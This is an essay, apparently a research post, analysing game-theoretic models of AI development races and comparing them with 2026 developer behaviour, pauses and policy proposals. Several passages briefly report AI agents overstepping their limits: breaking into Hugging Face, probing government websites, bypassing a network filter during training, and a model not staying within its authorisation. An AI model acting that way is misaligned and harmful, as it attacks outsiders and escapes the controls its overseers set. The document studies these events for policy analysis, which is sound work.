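Adding teams increases the danger because the gap between the best two shrinks. The danger is lower when a team doesn't know its position, because it can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race. A wide range of skill also lowers the danger. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, two teams with full enmity and no information would take every precaution.

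A company that cares only about profit may have almost the maximum amount of enmity, even if it doesn't hate its rivals. If the losers of the race earn nothing, their shareholders get nothing whether a rival succeeds or a catastrophe happens. Enmity is lower if the loser keeps a profitable business, and lower still for people with other values. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out that someone who would rather see an enemy win than cause an accident may decide that cutting corners isn't worth it.

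Other researchers assume that companies copy whatever has worked for others. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety works k times as fast as a careful one but risks losing everything. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of this game in which developers also earn money along the way, in proportion to their speed. When the final prize is much larger than that income, two careful developers do better than two careless ones if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/k, but carelessness still spreads if the chance is below 1 − 1/(3k). If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, carelessness therefore spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. It spreads because a careless developer takes the prize from a careful one whenever it avoids disaster.

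### Putting numbers on the race

None of this measures how much faster real companies would go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that for a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This is very roughly the period from human-level to superhuman AI.

Each developer in the model chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI systems more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. Danger comes both from deploying a capable system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings also make later systems safer.

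Delay therefore lets developers reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also exposes them to the dangers of that level for longer. Gan adds up the hazard rate over the whole period and calls the reduction in this total from one more month of delay "the value of a month". If nobody learned anything from safety research, this value would be negative and even a cautious industry would have no reason to slow down.

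A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of everything the industry has at stake, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning that prize. With three developers, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the three terms are

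0.25% + 0.5% + 7.5% = 8.25%

The 0.25 per cent comes from ordinary discounting, since money is worth less if it arrives later. The 0.5 per cent comes from an externality. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, so it will wait only if the safety benefit is three times as large. The 7.5 per cent comes from the contest for the prize. At that strength of contest, a developer with a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

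A common rule sets the same research share for every developer. It leaves everyone's odds unchanged and accounts for the whole hazard, so delay is acceptable under it whenever a month is worth 0.25 per cent. The table gives Gan's results, except for the 37-month figure, which follows from his formula.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
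| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, each counting all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Rivalry explains most of the difference between 18 and 69 months, but how much we attribute to it depends on whether we remove the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in the chance of catastrophe, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard is three times as willing to take risks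 for the prize.

Nobody has measured the strength of the contest. Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result is therefore conditional. If developers would really race that fast despite that much danger, discounting and the externality aren't enough to explain it.

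The 69-month figure looks less reliable than the 18-month one. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers before the takeoff period ends, whereas Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in one quarter. An industry that needed new models to keep such revenue would probably not agree to limit research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power. But even the more modest rule in the last row lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

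### Open publication and unilateral restraint

If every developer published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, so both the contest and the externality would disappear. Each developer's research would advance everyone's models and increase a danger they all shared. Each would then weigh the whole hazard against its own discounting, as under the common rule, and the industry would slow to the coordinated pace.

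Gan describes this as an ideal. A developer regains a head start if it delays publication or keeps any research secret. Foreign rivals would also get the results. A company interested only in profit faces a larger problem, because it would be giving away what it hopes to sell. Gan holds the prize constant, but earlier evidence on open-weight models suggests that free copies would reduce it. A smaller prize would also weaken the race, for the less attractive reason that developers would have less to win.

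One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. When one of the three developers slows its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. In this model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each developer keeps if it loses, where N is the number of developers. For three developers the threshold is three times, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

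Requiring more safety research helps, but developers undo part of the gain. If each had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, racing developers would put the other 75 per cent into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the chance would be 4 per cent. By the same reasoning, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

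### Where Gan's model stops fitting

For some plausible inputs, no value of κ makes three developers choose a 50 per cent research share. This happens if:

- the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent;
- a 12-month pause for safety work would leave that chance above about 49 per cent, where Gan assumes 40;
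- more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having models in use, as opposed to training new ones.

The 13-month limit matters because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. When the period is short, hurrying avoids a lot of exposure, so a month of delay is worth less. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, developers facing a 9-month period race as fast as the model allows, using 95 per cent of their computing power. The model's failure to fit is therefore not evidence that developers would stop racing.

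The 11.8 per cent limit matters even more. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the probability of a catastrophe. Those estimates aren't conditional on developers going at full speed, so the comparable figure should be higher. But anyone who puts that figure at 10 per cent can't use Gan's split, because discounting and the externality would then push developers past a 50 per cent share without any contest.

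Gan also tests a lower value of 25 per cent. The common rule then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent.

### More companies and more danger

In most of the models, more companies make the race riskier, but for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies, each of which splits its part between speed and safety. With more companies, a larger part of the pool goes to speed. Gan instead gives every additional developer its own computing power. If adding developers doesn't change the industry's hazard at a given research share, each developer races harder as the number grows. If each new developer brings its own hazard, individual developers may slow down, but total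 risk still rose as the number of developers went from one to five in every case Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size beyond which companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, which resembles Miller's argument about investors. In the model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, more resources can also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of them on safety. Beyond the critical market size, more resources increase the risk.

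The same researchers are more optimistic than Gan about restraint. In their model, a company that credibly commits to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Each model may be right about different markets, since Gan's developers respond the same way when the prize is large enough.

Researchers disagree more about whether greater danger would slow the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the maximum. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, and it ends both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

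Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. If the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

| Hazard rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | The companies race, and permanent pacing can't last |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing can last |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing can last, but racing at every opportunity can't |

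The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies get from racing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, even a cartel would race. The upper cutoff is the growth that one company gives up by slowing down alone. With g = 0.5, α = 30 per cent a year and β = 20 per cent, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 per cent a year. If the hazard is between the cutoffs, each company will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a company that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth.

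Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide a new AI model can build a lead before its rival reacts. At the same 12 per cent discount rate and 6 per cent annual hazard, pacing can last only if AI models become public within about 17 months. If the annual hazard is 10 per cent, companies could tolerate a delay of nearly eight years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found it dangerous, but in their older model companies choose once and can't respond to what they learn.

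Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. Two players have to decide whether to deploy AGI or wait. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability q, in which case the system is worth V and the slower player gets a share S of it. Otherwise, both players lose D. The payoffs are

deploy first: (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

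let the other deploy: S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels out, so a player deploys as soon as V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S) × q], however large D is. Suppose I is $100 billion, q is 80 per cent, D is $1,000 billion and the loser gets nothing. A player will then deploy once the system is worth $125 billion, although deployment has a positive expected value only above $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If D rises to $5,000 billion, the region's upper limit rises to $1,375 billion.

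The cancellation holds only if waiting doesn't change the danger. For a system worth $200 billion, deploying loses $140 billion on average and watching a rival deploy loses $200 billion, so a player deploys. But if holding back led the rival to take more care, raising q to 90 per cent, waiting would lose only $100 billion and the player should wait. Tan's result therefore applies to a rival who is about to deploy regardless, and doesn't show that danger never deters anyone.

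Tan makes a similar distinction in discussing RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In that model, the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. The disagreement is largely about whether a company can still influence its rival.

| | More companies | More danger |
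|---|---|---|
| Gan | More risk, and usually more speed | Slower, provided that delay makes AI safer |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More speed and more risk | Companies may race even at an expected loss |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Always two | Slower above a cutoff, if companies expect restraint |
| Tan | Always two | No effect on deployment |

### Prizes, catastrophes and beliefs

Several of these models give the winner everything, or nearly everything, but many customers today use AI from several developers at once. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would completely dominate the losers even after AGI.

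Sharing the prize makes a big difference. In the patent race with two companies, each spent $125 billion competing for the whole $1,000 billion. If the winner got 60 per cent and the loser 40 per cent, each would spend about $29 billion. In Tan's example, giving the loser 40 per cent eliminates the suicide region, because both thresholds become $625 billion. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 29 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent.

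Today's market may be a poor guide to later stages. If a developer can use its best model to build a better one faster than its rivals can, a small lead could become permanent. But companies can race even without a winner-takes-all prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies earn money throughout, and they still race when the hazard is low.

The models also assume that a catastrophe hits every company equally. That is reasonable for extinction, but less so for the accidents a company is more likely to cause, such as a fault in a bank's payments or a breach of a hospital's records. The company responsible may lose its customers to a rival, which gives it its own reason to be careful. If the loss D in Tan's model fell only on the company that deployed, it would no longer cancel out, and the company would wait until the system was worth $375 billion. Liability law can create a loss that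 falls only on the company responsible. But if an accident led governments to restrict every developer, they would all share the loss.

Since a company can't lose more than it owns, D is also at most the company's value, however much damage a catastrophe does. Fudenberg and Koh include this limit in their model by assuming that a disaster ends a company's profits but causes the company no other loss. They note that companies could sustain pacing more easily if they also cared about other people's losses.

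The danger can deter a company only if the company believes in it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of doom, and reasonable people enter very different numbers. In the earlier example, a company that put the hazard at 3 per cent a year would see racing as profitable, while one that put it at 20 per cent would prefer that both slow down. The sceptical company would probably determine how dangerous the race is, because the hazard depends on whichever company is furthest ahead. Using a laboratory game, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that even players who know the exact risk may focus more on their rivals than on the risk.

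## Checking the models against how developers behave

The race models describe imaginary companies, but some of their predictions are specific enough to compare with what real developers have done.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A developer with a small lead avoids precautions that slow it down | A costly delay by a developer whose rivals are close |
| One developer's restraint slows its rivals only a little (Gan) | Rivals that postpone their own training in response |
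| Danger doesn't deter a developer whose rival is about to deploy (Tan) | A developer that holds back a dangerous system while rivals sell theirs |
| Developers accept longer delays under a common rule than alone | Developers that oppose a common rule, or wait just as long without one |

Fudenberg and Koh's model is harder to refute because, at intermediate levels of danger, either a year of restraint or a year of racing would be compatible with it.

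Caution can be profitable, so a delay is evidence of a motive other than profit only if it costs the company more than it could expect to save. Suppose a two-month delay costs a developer $4 billion in sales, while releasing the system now carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $50 billion in damages, fines and lost customers. If two more months of work would prevent the accident, waiting saves $5 billion on average, which is more than the delay costs, so a company that cared only about profit would wait.

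### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment with people recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in pairs as rival companies. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who were level split the prize.

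Unsafe development also earned more points than safe development in every round. It earned 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But the winner, or both players in a tie, could lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who stayed safe for nine rounds would expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Players who cared about the risk should therefore have been much more careful in the 90 per cent group.

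Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found practically no difference (a standardised effect of 0.03). A separate measure of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. They later added a 10 per cent group, whose members chose unsafe development more often than the other players, by about a third of a standard deviation. One figure caption in the paper reverses this result, but the regressions and the discussion are consistent with it.

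The rival's behaviour mattered most. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 per cent. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in the regression that leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to take another risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

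Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. A setback hurt only the player responsible, which makes it more like an accident that hurts one company than a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The most useful finding for judging developers is that players copied each other. If companies do the same, one company's restraint could spread, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, but so could one company's carelessness.

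### Signs of a race

Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive use and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That share overstates the revenue Anthropic would lose by missing a release, because many of those customers had moved from an older Claude model and would probably have kept paying for it for a while.

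The lead among AI developers changes often. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 led it in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the lead changed at least twice in 13 months. On a different index, from the research firm Artificial Analysis, Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in early September 2026, and by the end of the month Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored five points higher than both. Such short leads give developers a reason to hurry. They also suggest that finishing first has so far brought only a few months' advantage, much less than the winner gets in most race models.

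Developers kept releasing models while their chief executives called for a slower pace. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* contrasts the launch with his appeal. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, ten days before its listing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

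There is some evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety testing, though a fast schedule doesn't prove that a company is careless. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both claims could be true, but automated tests can find only the problems somebody thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

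The companies have also changed their safety policies to take account of competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company must do before it releases a dangerous model. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit when OpenAI could adjust its requirements, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

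Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is very close to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. A company that expected rivals to copy its restraint would have had less reason to make the change.

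Companies also use little of their computing power for safety. Anthropic wrote that safety received 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, The Indian Express reports. Research and development accounts for roughly two thirds of Anthropic's computing costs, so safety received about 4 per cent of the total, slightly less than the 5 per cent Gan assumes. For research done by AI systems, the safety share was 12 per cent.

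These figures cover one week and depend on what Anthropic counts as safety work. They also leave out staff, who may matter more than chips for some of this research. The race models would predict that the share falls when rivals get closer, but nobody has published figures over a long enough period to test that. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that much.

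### Delays and what explains them

OpenAI interrupted some of its training in August 2026, after finding that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), for two weeks it stopped training its latest models for deployment, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also had incidents, and wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

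Fear of legal and commercial consequences explains these pauses at least as well as conscience does. A company that knows its agents have attacked outsiders and changes nothing will struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable care if they do it again. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was also investigating the large developers. And customers who give an agent access to their computers want to know that it won't break into other people's.

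OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and use that involved tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In either case, OpenAI had strong legal and commercial reasons to stop, as well as moral ones.

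OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the race models. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The news came six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, so OpenAI gave up a chance to respond to a rival that had just moved ahead.

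This counts against Tan's prediction that danger doesn't affect deployment, although his result concerns a catastrophe that would hit everyone. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused an accident that customers and courts would have blamed on OpenAI alone. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A company interested only in profit might well have made the same decision.

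The delay to OpenAI's listing is weaker evidence. Mint (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wouldn't go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because shareholders might press it to put their expectations first. His concern is reasonable, but private investors also expect a return, and OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If they provide the money, delaying the listing won't slow OpenAI's research.

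OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to wait, and these would be enough to explain the decision. AI shares were falling and the company was making large losses. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received the other AI listings.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a delay costs Meta less than it would cost Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company delayed a model because it was dangerous or because it wasn't good enough yet.

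Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next large model from November to January is the best candidate for an act of conscience. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. In his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

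Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Reassigning staff is more expensive than changing a date. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

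In Gan's model, a developer racing against two others accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by about 8 percentage points, so a six-week delay would have to reduce it by roughly 11. Anthropic may believe its security work achieves that much. It seems more likely that Anthropic thinks a small lead matters less than Gan assumes, or that it cares about harm to others that it would never have to pay for.

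The delay also has a commercial explanation, since Anthropic said it needed the time partly to protect its model weights, on which its revenue depends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, describing it as a measure against theft. Nobody outside the company can check the original date or decide when the work is finished. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

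Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. Four months is long enough to matter commercially, but Mythos is very good at finding security flaws, so an earlier general release could also have exposed Anthropic to blame for attacks by its customers.

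Caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many employees joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in adopting the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Since a developer can't easily compete without good researchers, recruiting gives a profit-seeking company a reason for restraint that the race models leave out.

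This effect has limits. Amodei admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices partly to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much those practices matter. Even so, staff opinion probably constrains developers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

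### Calls for a common rule

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. These endorsements are consistent with several of the race models, in which even companies that race would profit from a rule that slows everyone down, and that profit is reason enough to ask for one.

Critics see more self-interested reasons. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the appeal came from the leading company as it prepared to sell shares. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that only large developers can afford the fixed costs of audits. That concern is reasonable for audits, but a limit on training the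 largest models would mostly restrict the companies asking for it.

The rival chief executives also endorsed different things. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities might prevent some accidents, but companies would continue the research race in secret, and secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

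| Proposal | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development | Nobody |
| Amodei's first step, September | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises |
| Amodei's second step | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | Nobody |
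| Amodei's third step | Coordination with China and other countries | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies, by a voluntary promise |

Employees of frontier developers wrote the first of these proposals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They say that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They see this pressure from the inside, so their account is useful evidence for the race models, although it also gives their employers an excuse for not slowing down alone.

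Amodei's first step could make the others more practical, because evaluators inside a company could check whether it was keeping its promises, which would make rivals more willing to rely on those promises. The second step faces an obstacle in competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

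On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which sets no limit on the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' commitment to carry out the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who checks its work and how.

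### What has happened since October

Developers have since proposed more specific limits. In November Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to train a model beyond a certain score until they could monitor its behaviour well enough. The score would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and its latest models below 0.8. Standard perplexity can't fall below 1, so OpenAI must be using a rescaled version.

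A shared measure would help companies check whether their rivals were complying. But Pachocki didn't name a first limit, and he concedes that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and keep racing by improving those methods.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic is already waiting, but only for 14 days. The difference, which Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, fits the prediction that developers accept longer delays under a common rule than they do alone. If a new model were ready every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8 per cent, while a 90-day wait could lengthen it by about half.

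Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, so Anthropic may extend them. But thezvi concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators unilaterally and considered the rest of Amodei's programme useful only if the whole industry took part. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The distinction is difficult because a better way of making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful to customers.

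Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the British prime minister's call for a global agreement to keep humans in control. These statements do not bind the companies until somebody agrees on the limits and enforces them. Ya Libnan reports that, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

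Governments may be the larger obstacle to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China responded with hostility. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for new restrictions. A company that expects stricter rules may want to look responsible before politicians write them, which is another commercial explanation for restraint in late 2026.

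Anthropic's delay will also test how rivals respond to one company's restraint. Google's autumn releases are weak evidence of that response, because Google must have trained those models before it could have known about the delay. A decision by Google or OpenAI to postpone its next large training run, without an incident forcing it, would be more informative. Neither had announced such a postponement by early December.

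## Separating the profit motive from other motives

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they wanted something besides profit, so the existence of these companies doesn't show that a company interested only in profit would have begun the same work. These statements are weak evidence of the founders' motives, since claiming a noble purpose helps a company recruit staff and win over politicians. It is more useful to look at who funded the companies before they had revenue, and what changed once they needed more money than donors would give.

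### Who paid before there was revenue

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. They had nothing to sell, and few researchers took human-level AI seriously. Some of their first investors had unusual reasons for investing. Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also invested, was already worried that AI might destroy humanity. But DeepMind also raised money from ordinary venture capital firms.

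Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's accounts for 2018 show a loss of £470 million on revenue of £103 million, which came from other companies in the same group. It made its first annual profit in 2020. The years of losses show that DeepMind needed an owner with a large income from something else. They don't prove that Google was being charitable, since drug companies also lose money on research for years.

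OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders announced that they wouldn't need to make a financial return. They already had human-level AI in mind, and the AI Now Institute quotes their remark that it was "hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society". Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. It didn't sell access to a model until 2020.

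Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and Tallinn led the company's first funding round. The largest investor in 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud, who put in about $500 million. He also gave money to reduce the risks of AI, so his motives for investing were mixed. After his business collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

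Whether an investor interested only in profit would have funded OpenAI in 2015 depends on the odds of success they assumed. Suppose success would be worth $500 billion to the developer 15 years later, and the investor wanted a return of 20 per cent a year for the risk. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the project was worth about $325 million, much less than the $1 billion that donors had pledged. With a 5 per cent chance, it was worth $1.6 billion. Nobody had a good way to choose between those odds, and most investors could find something easier to judge.

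OpenAI's founders were also motivated by fear of Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be better if somebody other than Google developed it first. This is a reason to build human-level AI even at a loss. However, it makes sense only if Google or somebody else would have built it anyway, so Altman was relying on a forecast that other companies had enough motive to build it.

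### Why OpenAI took investors

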